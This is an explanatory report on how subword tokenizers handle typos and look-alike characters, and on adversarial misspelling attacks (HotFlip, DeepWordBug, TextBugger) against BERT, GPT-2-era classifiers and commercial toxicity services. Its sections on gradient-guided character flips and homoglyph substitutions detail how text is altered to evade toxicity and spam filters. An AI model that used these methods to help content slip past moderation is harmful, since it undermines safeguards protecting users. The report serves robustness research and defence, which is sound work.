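# Typos, Look-Alike Characters and Subword Tokenization in Pretrained Language Models

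## How language models split text into words, characters and subwords

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A pretrained one has learned to do this from a large general corpus before anyone adapts it to a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. People often drop letters, double them or hit the neighbouring key when they type, and occasionally someone picks a wrong character on purpose to fool the model. Research on robustness to typos measures how often such changes, which a human reader may barely notice, alter a model's output. Much of that research concerns the tokenizer, the component that processes text before it reaches the network.

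The network takes only numbers as input, so a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with its index in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each index selects one vector from a table, and the network computes with these vectors (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*). The tokens "hop" and "hope" have separate entries in that table, and their indices don't show that the tokens share three letters. A model can learn some of this connection in training. *Between words and characters*, a survey of tokenization by Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), cites work by Itzhak and Levy that recovered spellings from pretrained models of this type.

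### Words, characters, subwords

The obvious way to split text is into words, but a model's vocabulary is limited. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) reports that neural translation systems typically stopped at 30,000 to 50,000 words. Any word outside the vocabulary becomes the unknown token (UNK). Lecture slides from the University of Washington show a sentence about the Milky Way in which UNK has replaced "Milky". Suppose "terrible" is the only word in a review that expresses an opinion, and the reviewer types "terible". If the vocabulary contains "terrible" but not the misspelling, the model loses the opinion and receives the same UNK token it would receive for a rare surname.

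Splitting text into characters avoids this problem. Any one alphabet has few characters, every new word is a sequence of familiar symbols, and a typo disturbs the sequence only where it occurs. However, character sequences are much longer than word sequences, which slows both training and use, and Mielke and colleagues count this as a major reason why few people adopted them. The full list of characters is also long, since version 13.0 of Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, has 143,859 codes. Text can instead be split into bytes, the units in which computers store it. There are only 256 possible bytes, and they can encode any character. In the common UTF-8 encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter two, so sequences get longer still. Some pretrained models have nevertheless taken characters or bytes as input since 2020.

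Subword tokens became the standard compromise between words and characters. The tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, so a vocabulary of moderate size covers nearly all text and sequences stay fairly short. Sennrich and colleagues also argued for subwords on linguistic grounds, because most rare words consist of smaller parts that a model can learn separately. They examined 100 rare words from their German training text and found 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with a transparent ending, like "sweetish" in English. This argument does not extend to misspellings. A misspelled word is also rare, so the tokenizer splits it, but there is no reason to expect the pieces to mean anything.

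Subwords have been the usual choice since that work appeared. Altıntaş and colleagues compared fourteen existing tokenizers in 2026, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, and only one, ByT5's, works on plain bytes.

### WordPiece

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT in *BERT* (2018). The network learns by filling in hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Its tokenizer, WordPiece, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (*Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the more exact figure of 30.5 thousand). Adding one output layer and training further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning, turns BERT into a classifier, and researchers usually test it with typos in this form.

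Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, set out the splitting rule:

1. Cut the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks.
2. Find the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word, and make it the first token.
3. Do the same with what remains, over and over, until the word is used up. Pieces from inside a word carry the mark ## and count as separate vocabulary entries, so "less" and "##less" are different tokens.
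4. If at some point nothing in the vocabulary matches, throw away the pieces found so far and replace the whole word with UNK.

BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "lossless" into loss and ##less. It greedily takes the longest match at each step and never backtracks to check whether a shorter one would leave a better remainder, so a changed letter near the front of a word can shift every boundary after it.

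Under step 4, a single unmatched character can turn a whole word into UNK. A toy vocabulary from Song and colleagues contains a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. With it, the string "abcdz" becomes a, ##b, ##c, ##dz. If the final z is deleted, the first three pieces still match, but no piece covers the remaining d, so the whole string becomes UNK. This should be uncommon in BERT for ordinary English typos, because its vocabulary contains single letters. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "robustnesss", with an extra s, which becomes robust, ##ness, ##s. The risk of UNK is greater with characters outside the vocabulary.

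### Byte-level BPE, and Unigram

Sennrich and colleagues adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data-compression method, to text. To learn a vocabulary, BPE splits every word of the training text into characters, adds a mark for the end of the word, counts all adjacent pairs, and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs. It then repeats the counting and joining. Each round adds one symbol to the vocabulary and one rule to an ordered list of merges. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

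Sennrich and colleagues derive four merges from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", using a dot to mark the end of a word. In order, the merges join r and · into r·, l and o into lo, lo and w into low, and e and r· into er·. They split "lower", which was not among the four words, sensibly into low and er·. Swapping the w and e gives "loewr". The first two merges still apply, but the third fails because w no longer follows lo, and the fourth fails because e no longer comes before r·. The result is four tokens, lo, e, w and r·, none of which appear in the split of "lower".

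WordPiece learns its vocabulary in a similar way, but it chooses the merges that most improve a simple language model's fit to the training text. It then splits words using only the finished vocabulary, not the merges.

Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters. GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues trained on millions of web pages to predict text from left to right (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*), uses it with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (*Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). Liu, Ott and colleagues built RoBERTa by training BERT's design for longer on about ten times as much text (*RoBERTa*, 2019). They used GPT-2's method, with a vocabulary of about 50,000. Since any text is a sequence of bytes, neither model needs an unknown token. In early trials, Liu and colleagues found byte-level BPE slightly worse than BERT's encoding on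 some tasks, but they chose it because it can encode any text.

Despite its name, byte-level BPE gives the model merged tokens rather than individual bytes. It removes UNK, but a typo can still break up the merges, as it did with "loewr".

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) proposed the Unigram tokenizer, which gives every piece a probability and chooses the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. It therefore compares whole splits, whereas WordPiece and BPE build a split step by step without revising earlier steps. Training starts with far more candidate pieces than the vocabulary needs and repeatedly discards those that contribute least to the likelihood of the training text.

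Kudo also points out that, with all these methods, one text usually has many possible splits into valid tokens. "Hello" can be split as Hell/o, H/ello or He/llo, and each split gives the model a different list of indices and therefore a different input. A non-canonical tokenization is any split other than the one the tokenizer would produce, and it lets researchers change the tokens without changing the text.

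### One letter changed, and the tokens counted

For example, a small invented vocabulary might contain the word beginnings "hope" and "hop", the inner piece ##less, and every letter from a to z both as a beginning and as an inner piece. WordPiece's rule would then split "hopeless" into hope and ##less.

Replacing the first e in "hopeless" with w, its neighbour on the keyboard, gives "hopwless". The longest match at the start of the word is now hop instead of hope. The remainder, "wless", splits into ##w and ##less, so the word becomes three tokens instead of two. The token-edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Here it is two, because hop replaces hope and ##w is inserted. Other edits to the same word give quite different distances.

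| Text | Edit | Tokens | Token-edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopeless | none | hope, ##less | 0 |
| hopwless | first e becomes w | hop, ##w, ##less | 2 |
| hopelwss | second e becomes w | hope, ##l, ##w, ##s, ##s | 4 |
| hopelesss | extra s at the end | hope, ##less, ##s | 1 |

Every misspelling in the table differs from the original by one character. Readers would find them about equally bad, and may well miss the extra s. But the model's input changes by one to four tokens, and the worst misspelling destroys the piece that made the word negative.

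Real tokenizers behave in the same way. BERT's tokenizer splits "inspird", a misspelling of "inspire", into ins, ##pi, ##rd, which Sun and colleagues offer as one explanation of the model's trouble with typos. In this report, segmentation damage means the harm that arises because an edited word is split into different tokens. A typo may also cause harm in other ways, since a misspelling is itself an unfamiliar string, and the number of changed tokens does not by itself show how much the output will change. Not every typo breaks a word into pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues note that "teh" is more likely to have its own token if the tokenizer was trained on web pages full of it than on carefully edited text.

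### Edits, typos and attackers

Four character edits recur throughout this literature. An insertion adds a character ("oh" becomes "ooh"), a deletion removes one ("school" becomes "schol"), a substitution replaces one ("oh" becomes "0h", with a zero), and a swap exchanges two neighbouring characters ("form" becomes "from"). A substitution can be nearly invisible if it uses a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as the Cyrillic о for the Latin o. With the invented vocabulary above, a Cyrillic о in "hopeless" would match nothing, and the whole word would become UNK. A byte-level tokenizer would instead split the word around the letter's two unfamiliar bytes.

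The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. The standard version, Levenshtein distance, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, so swapping two adjacent characters counts as two edits. A common variant counts a swap as one. The difference matters when an attack is limited to one edit.

Even a limit of one or two edits allows many variants of a sentence. A word of n lower-case letters allows n deletions, n − 1 swaps, 25n substitutions and 26(n + 1) insertions, for a total of 53n + 25 single edits (a few of which produce the same string). A five-letter word therefore has 290 single edits, and a sentence of twenty such words has 5,800, which a computer can check one by one. With one edit in each of two words, the sentence has about 16 million variants.

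Random typos are edits made without regard to the model's output, whereas adversarial typos are found by searching for edits that make the model fail. The text alone doesn't show which kind a typo is, since a misspelling such as "inspird" could be either. Tests with random typos approximate the mistakes of careless users, while tests with adversarial typos show how badly a model can perform when someone is trying to make it fail.

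How well the search works depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can see inside the model and compute gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in each part of the input. Sun and colleagues, for instance, find the token with the largest gradient, trace it back to its word and try keyboard typos there. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit text and observe the output, which may be a probability for each label or just the label. The attacker then has to work by trial and error, so the number of queries matters. Attackers can also find typos that defeat a model they have access to and try them on a closed one.

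### Measuring robustness

Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 film reviews correctly. An attacker who is allowed to change one character in each review finds an edit that makes the label wrong for 27 of those 90. The classifier now labels 63 of the 100 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 63%. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct labels that the attack made wrong, which is 27 out of 90, or 30%. Dividing by all 100 reviews would give 27%, so comparing success rates between papers requires checking which denominator each one uses.

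Suppose next that somebody patiently tries every permitted edit on the 63 survivors and finds 9 more that fail. That leaves 54 reviews which no permitted edit can turn, and the robust accuracy is 54%. Formally, if S(x) is the set containing a text x and all its permitted variants, f is the classifier and y the correct label, then over N texts

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i],$$

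where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum means that a single failing variant is enough to lose the text.

Accuracy under attack is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search missed an edit that would have worked. One short sentence can have 16 million variants, and most attacks try only a small fraction of them. A comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested with the same kinds of edit, the same budget and an equally thorough search.

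All three measures also assume that the edit doesn't change the right answer. This is usually true, but changing one letter can turn "not good" into "now good", and a classifier that changes its label in response has not made a mistake.

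## HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, 2017 to 2018

Three attacks from 2017 and 2018 set the pattern for later work on typos. HotFlip uses a model's gradients to find the most damaging character changes. DeepWordBug finds the words that matter most to the output and misspells them. TextBugger works similarly but can also replace a whole word with a related one. The original papers tested these attacks on classifiers that take whole words or single characters as input, and on commercial services whose inner workings were hidden. None of the three was designed for subword models. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still used TextBugger, with the default settings of a public software library, as one of three robustness tests.

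### Why character models looked safe

A word-level classifier replaces most misspelled words with the unknown-word token, UNK, whereas a character-level classifier still receives every letter. A misspelled word shares most of its letters with the correct one, so it seemed reasonable to expect a character-level classifier to treat the two alike.

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, listed among the advantages of their design that it might learn misspellings and emoticons naturally. Their network slides small filters along a text and takes only characters as input, each encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the character's place in an alphabet of 70. They also assembled AG's News, a set of 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four classes (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology). Other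 researchers later tested both HotFlip and DeepWordBug on this dataset.

*Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015) supplied some evidence for this hope. Its model uses filters to detect short groups of letters within each word, further layers to combine the results into one vector per word, and a recurrent network called an LSTM to process the vectors in order. The LSTM therefore treats words with similar vectors similarly. The model had no vocabulary entry for "looooook", yet the known word with the nearest vector was "look". But in the same test, the nearest neighbour of "his" was "hhs", which the paper calls a clear mistake and suggests may be due to the small training set.

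### How HotFlip finds a character

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) turned this character-aware design into a news classifier, CharCNN-LSTM, and attacked it with white-box access. A text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, has 13,800 possible single substitutions, and trying each one would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward run, which gives the loss, and one backward run, which gives the gradient. The loss, J, rises as the probability of the correct label falls.

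Replacing character a with character b changes the one-hot input in exactly two places. The entry for a drops from 1 to 0, and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The flip is therefore a vector v with −1 at a, +1 at b, and zeros everywhere else in the text. Multiplying it by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the change in loss:

$$\Delta J \approx \nabla_x J \cdot v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

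HotFlip estimates how much replacing a character would increase the model's loss by subtracting the loss gradient for the old character from the gradient for the new one, both taken at the position of the flip. It computes this difference for every position and every replacement, then chooses the flip with the largest value.

One of the articles in the experiment describes South Africa's Soweto township marking its hundredth birthday in a "mood of optimism". The classifier labelled it World with 57% confidence. Suppose the gradients for three possible flips in "mood" are as follows (the numbers are invented):

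| Flip | Result | Gradient at new character | Gradient at old character | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d to n | moon | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| d to P | mooP | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| m to x | xood | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The x has the largest gradient of the new characters, but it would replace an m that was already raising the loss, so the net gain is small. "Moon" has the highest estimate. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues rejected any change that produced a word in the vocabulary, because it might alter the meaning, so the remaining choice is "mooP".

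A confidence of 57% corresponds to a loss of 0.56 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.57). Adding 1.3 gives 1.86, or a probability of about 16% for World. In the real experiment, "mooP" made the classifier 95% confident in Science/Technology, so World had a probability of at most 5%, a loss of at least 3.0. The invented estimate is far too low, but it only needs to be good enough to rank the flips usefully. It assumes that the loss changes linearly, which may not hold over a step as large as swapping one character for another.

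An insertion moves the later characters of a word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a chain of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it flips the t to an exclamation mark and the empty place after it to a t. A deletion moves the later characters one place to the left, so "actor" becomes "actr" when the o flips to r and the final r flips to an empty place. The estimate for a chain is the sum of its gradient differences. A long chain could reach a high total just by having many terms, so HotFlip divides the sum by the length of the change vector, √(2N) for N flips.

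One change is often not enough. After each change HotFlip computes the gradient again on the altered text, and it scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimates. A greedy search keeps only the best text at each step. HotFlip's beam search keeps several, so a change that looks second-best at first can still win later. With a beam of 10 texts and 20 changes, the search needs about 200 forward and 200 backward runs. Testing every substitution at each of those points would take about 2.8 million forward runs. (The shortcut relies on fixed character positions, which a subword model doesn't have, since a changed letter can change the whole list of tokens.)

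Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, noted that the flip with the best estimate may not be the best flip. Their variant, HotFlip+, uses gradients to shortlist flips and then runs the model on them. Against a character-based classifier of toxic comments, HotFlip+ needed 3.2 flips on average, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10, 13.8 for HotFlip with a greedy search, and 56 for random flips. The extra checks made each HotFlip+ attack take nearly three times as long as HotFlip with a beam of 10.

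### The news classifier under attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran HotFlip on a tenth of the AG's News test set and allowed it to change up to 10% of the characters in each article. For more than 90% of the articles, the classifier mislabelled the altered version with a confidence of at least 0.9. With the confidence threshold lowered to 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200, so reversals from a single letter, like "mooP", are not typical. About 80% of the changes were substitutions, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

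People labelled the altered articles much more accurately than the classifier did. At least three crowd workers labelled each of 600 articles. The classifier had labelled the original version of every article correctly, but it mislabelled the 300 that HotFlip had altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

HotFlip then tested adversarial training, in which a model also learns from attacked texts with their correct labels. Beam search was too slow to run during training, so the training attack computed the gradient once per article and applied the best flips all at once, up to 20% of the characters. The paper compared this with two other kinds of training noise and ran new attacks on each retrained model, using only substitutions.

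| Attacked examples used in training | Error on clean articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Character changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's own substitutions helped most and even lowered the error on clean articles slightly. But the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. If the success rate counts only articles that the classifier first labelled correctly, accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to about 28%. Ebrahimi and colleagues considered the remaining error unacceptable. They blamed it on training with a quick attack but testing with beam search, which is stronger.

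### DeepWordBug: misspell the words that matter

A company that offers a classifier online does not usually share its gradients. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, therefore designed DeepWordBug for black-box access, where the attacker sees only the probability the classifier assigns to each label. Researchers still classify attacks by the access they require. For example, *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, lists HotFlip as a white-box attack and TextBugger as one that works in both settings.

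DeepWordBug first estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's output, and Gao and colleagues tried four scores for this. The table shows each score for "awful" in "a truly awful film", using invented probabilities for the correct label, "negative".

| Score | What it compares | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | The full text before and after "awful" becomes UNK | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |
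| Temporal Head | "a truly awful" and "a truly" | 0.93 − 0.52 = 0.41 |
| Temporal Tail | "awful film" and "film" | 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 |
| Combined | Head plus λ times Tail, here with λ = 1 | 0.41 + 0.44 = 0.85 |

Temporal Head suits recurrent networks, which process text from left to right, but it ignores everything after the word, while Temporal Tail ignores everything before it. The Combined score uses the text on both sides, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses.

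The attack then misspells words, starting with the highest-scoring, until it reaches its edit limit. Its four types of character edit can turn "Computer" into "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer". The attack doesn't query the classifier again while it edits. This keeps the number of queries roughly proportional to the length of the text, but DeepWordBug therefore never checks whether another misspelling of the same word would have worked better.

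Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight data sets of news, reviews, questions, encyclopedia entries and email, with at most 30 edits per text. A word-level LSTM lost 68% of its accuracy on average with the Temporal Tail score, and the character-level network of Zhang and colleagues lost 48% with Replace-1. Both figures are relative losses. On AG's News, for example, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, a drop of 69 percentage points and a relative loss of 76%.

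Most of the accuracy loss came from choosing the right words to misspell. When the attack misspelled randomly chosen words, the LSTM's accuracy fell by only 7% on average. The published average loss for choosing words by gradient is 16%, but the paper reports both an accuracy of 48.5% and a loss of 10.13% for this attack on AG's News, and these can't both be right. If the accuracy is correct, the average loss was about 21%, still far below 68%.

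Thirty edits is a lot, though, for the AG's News articles in these tests, which averaged about 41 words. With one edit per word, the attack could misspell nearly three quarters of an average article. The errors are obvious in one altered business email, which begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an". In the spam data, 30 words made up only about 16% of an average email, and Gao and colleagues report that many attacks already worked with five edits. Readers notice the changes more reliably when they are looking for them. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applied DeepWordBug to articles submitted to large language models for peer review. People who compared the long articles often failed to identify the altered version, but once they knew about the attack and examined the text closely, they located the changes with 96% accuracy.

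### Why the kind of misspelling hardly mattered

Substituting, deleting or inserting a letter did almost equal damage to the word-level LSTM, because it receives the same input each time. "Computnr", "Compter" and "Comnputer" are all missing from its vocabulary, so each becomes UNK. Swapping letters did somewhat less damage, but only because a swap counts as two edits in Levenshtein distance, so the same edit budget covers half as many words.

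Most misspellings become UNK, but some happen to be other words. Gao and colleagues considered this very unlikely, since there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and a vocabulary rarely holds more than 50,000 words. That calculation underestimates the chance for short words, because a typo is not a random string ("form" and "from" are one swap apart). The attack worked about equally well whether the LSTM's vocabulary held 5,000 words or 20,000, presumably because the added words were correctly spelled.

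The altered texts also worked against models other than the one they were made for. They reduced the accuracy of other LSTMs, including some with different word vectors, from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Altered words that become UNK in one model also lower the accuracy of any other model that replaces them with UNK.

About 70% of the UNK tokens in the email data were in spam, probably because spammers already misspell words on purpose. Turning ordinary words into UNK therefore makes an email look more like spam, which helps someone who wants a colleague's message blocked but hinders a spammer trying to get past the filter.

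None of this carries over directly to subword models, where the choice of edit can matter, as the example of "hopeless" showed.

It could matter for the character-level network as well. On this network, DeepWordBug ranked single characters and replaced the chosen ones with spaces, turning "could" into "co ld". In Zhang and colleagues' encoding, a space is a vector of zeros, the same as a character outside the alphabet. If Gao and colleagues kept that encoding, the edit erased the letter, and Replace-1 measured the effect of that same erasure. This may be why Replace-1 did so much better on the character model than Temporal Tail, which caused an average loss of only 32%. The loss from Replace-1 ranged from 20% on the spam data to 66% on AG's News.

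### TextBugger and the commercial services

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, kept the idea of ranking words first but added a check of each change. With white-box access, their attack ranks words by the gradient of the correct label's probability. With black-box access, it goes through these steps:

1. Submit each sentence of the document separately. Drop the sentences whose label differs from the document's, and start with the one that receives the highest confidence.
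2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn, and rank the words by how far the confidence falls.
3. Make five altered versions of the top word, submit each, and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word.

The five changes look like this when applied to "awful":

| Change | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space into a short word | aw ful |
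| Delete | Remove a letter other than the first or last | awfl |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring inner letters | afwul |
| Substitute-C | Use a similar-looking character or a neighbouring key | awfu1 |
| Substitute-W | Use one of the five words with the nearest vectors | terrible |

TextBugger is not purely a character attack because Substitute-W replaces whole words, so a high success rate alone does not measure sensitivity to typos. In the tests on toxic comments, however, TextBugger used Substitute-W least often of its five edit types. It used Substitute-C, which covers look-alikes such as a zero for an o, most often on every service.

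TextBugger also requires the altered text to stay similar to the original. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts both texts into vectors, and the attack fails if their cosine similarity falls to 0.8 or below, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This limits the number of changes, but the similarity score itself comes from a neural network, which may not handle misspellings as people do.

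Li and colleagues first attacked their own word-level models with white-box access. On film reviews, TextBugger succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases and changed between 4% and 10% of the words. Randomly altering 10% of the words never succeeded in more than 3%. They then turned to services run by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others. On long film reviews, the attack reversed every correct sentiment label from Microsoft Azure and Amazon, and for Amazon it changed only 1.2% of the words. Toxic comments were harder:

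| Toxicity classifier | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| IBM | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Facebook fastText | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| ParallelDots | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

Some of TextBugger's advantage over DeepWordBug comes from looser rules. DeepWordBug always altered 10% of the words, while TextBugger could keep changing words in difficult texts, and on Aylien's service it changed nearly a third of the words on average. TextBugger could also replace whole words and pick the best of five candidates. On Perspective, however, it did better than DeepWordBug while changing fewer words. A spelling checker placed in front of Perspective cut TextBugger's success rate to 35.6%. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their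 next versions, so the figures apply to the services as they were in 2018.

Perspective was vulnerable even to an attacker who didn't query it during the search. Gil and colleagues trained a small network to imitate HotFlip+'s attacks on their own toxicity classifier, used it to alter 136 toxic comments, and submitted the results to Perspective. With an average of five flips per comment, 42% lost their toxic label, although some of these moved only to "uncertain". Changing "die" to "dke" in one comment lowered its toxicity score from 0.82 to 0.32.

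In the TextBugger user study, 297 crowd workers labelled 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. They correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They also marked anything that looked wrong, finding 30.1% of the planted changes and only 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot. Among the look-alikes, workers mostly noticed a 0 in place of an o and seldom noticed a 1 in place of an l.

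Li and colleagues also retrained their models on 2,000 altered texts per data set, after which the models mislabelled between 11% and 28% of the adversarial texts. Gao and colleagues had a similar result with 20,000 altered texts, which raised accuracy on DeepWordBug's output from about 12% to 62%. HotFlip still had a 69% success rate after adversarial training, but this may have been a harder test, because Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for new edits against each retrained model. Li and colleagues describe their measure as the share of adversarial texts that the new model gets wrong, which suggests that they reused texts made for the old one. A model that has learned to resist those texts can still fail against a new search.

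### Lost words and wrong words

Word-level and character-level classifiers fail in different ways. The word-level model loses the misspelled word and has to decide from the rest of the text. The character-level model always computes a vector for the misspelling, but that vector can be close to the vector of an unrelated word. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of several words that HotFlip had altered:

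| Original | After one edit | Nearest known words |
|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress |

The original word was not among the five nearest in any of these cases. The words nearest "actr" still relate to acting, but those nearest "loral" relate to ethics rather than geography. The authors picked these examples because the original had dropped out of the list, so the table shows what can happen, not how often. It does show that the hope raised by "looooook" was too general. Repeating a letter leaves most of the letter groups in a word intact, but this classifier's filters cover six characters at a time, so one edit in the middle of a short word can disturb nearly everything they detect.

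Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that character-level models are more brittle than word-level models because they assign a vector to every possible string, which leaves little empty space between words. They also give an attacker more distinct inputs to choose from. A sentence of twenty five-letter words has 5,800 possible single edits. For a word-level model, nearly all of them produce one of twenty inputs, each with a different word replaced by UNK. For a character-level model, almost every edit produces a new input, so the attacker can search for the one that most harms the model's prediction.

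Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a word-level sentiment classifier by replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech. They found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Because the test included no misspellings, it does not show that word-level models handle typos better than character-level models. DeepWordBug did misspell words, and it reduced the word-level LSTM's accuracy more than the character-level network's. That comparison was uneven, because 30 edits damaged 30 separate words in the LSTM's input, while several of the 30 characters erased from the character model's input could fall within one word.

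## What single typos did to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from 2019

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) halved BERT's accuracy on film reviews with one well-chosen edit per sentence. This left BERT less accurate than a much simpler model that reads whole words. They note that subword tokens had been expected to remedy both kinds of failure, since a misspelled English word rarely becomes UNK in BERT and one of its pieces may survive the typo.

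BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, so these results describe older models. Of the later models that *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) covers in its literature review, GPT-4 came closest to human resilience.

### Every single edit, tried in turn

Pruthi and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Their attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert any letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. To keep the text readable, the attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, any word shorter than four letters, or very common words such as "the".

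For one edit, they ran the classifier on every permitted variant, stopping if the label changed, so the one-edit figures below are exact robust accuracies for this set of edits. For two edits, they kept the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and tried every edit to the other words. This search can miss a pair that would have changed the label, so the two-edit figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

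| Input to the model | No edit | One edit | Two edits | Correct labels lost to one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

BERT scored 11 points higher than the word-only model on unedited text, but 13 points lower after one edit. A program that always answered "positive" would score about 50%, with or without typos.

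One review calls its film "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Typing "beuatiful", or leaving the o out of "downbeat", was enough to change a classifier's label to negative. In a small check, human readers still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. BERT's accuracy at recognizing paraphrases also fell, from 89% to 60% with one edit and 31% with two, on a set of 200 sentence pairs.

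Pruthi and colleagues attribute the ranking to the number of distinct inputs an attacker can produce. Almost every misspelling gives BERT a different input, as with the older character-level models, while the word-only model mostly receives UNK. The results for each type of edit fit this explanation. The second column counts the permitted edits to "beautiful".

| Edit | Choices in "beautiful" | Whole words | Characters | BERT |
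|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 6 | 64.3% | 53.6% | 64.1% |
| Deletion | 7 | 63.7% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| Keyboard substitution | about 30 | 60.2% | 40.8% | 54.3% |
| Insertion | about 200 | 60.0% | 33.8% | 46.2% |

When the attacker can only swap letters, BERT and the word-only model end up at the same accuracy. When the attacker can insert letters instead, accuracy falls another 18 points for BERT and another 20 for the character model, but only 4 for the word-only model. Even those 4 points may not come from a wider choice of inputs, since some swaps change nothing, such as swapping the two inner letters of "good".

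The experiment doesn't show that the tokenizer caused all of BERT's loss. The other three models are LSTMs without BERT's pretraining, and they also differ from it in size, design and input. The word-only and character-only models are more alike, so comparing them gives better evidence for the explanation.

### A typo in the right word

A search through every edit finds the most harmful typo, which may be far worse than an ordinary one. In Adv-BERT, Sun and colleagues compared typos in different words of the same sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on SST, then misspelled the words with the largest gradients, the words with the smallest gradients, or words chosen at random.

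| Typos per sentence | Largest gradient | Smallest gradient | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% or 70.3% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

The paper gives two figures for a single typo in the word with the largest gradient, 69.0% in one table and 70.3% in another. The 22.6-point fall reported in the text matches 70.3%. With either figure, a single typo did about twenty times as much damage in the most influential word as in the least influential one.

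The first column stops falling after about seven typos because the search keeps returning to words it has already misspelled. Typos in random words continue to affect new words, and from the seventh typo on they do more harm than those chosen by the search.

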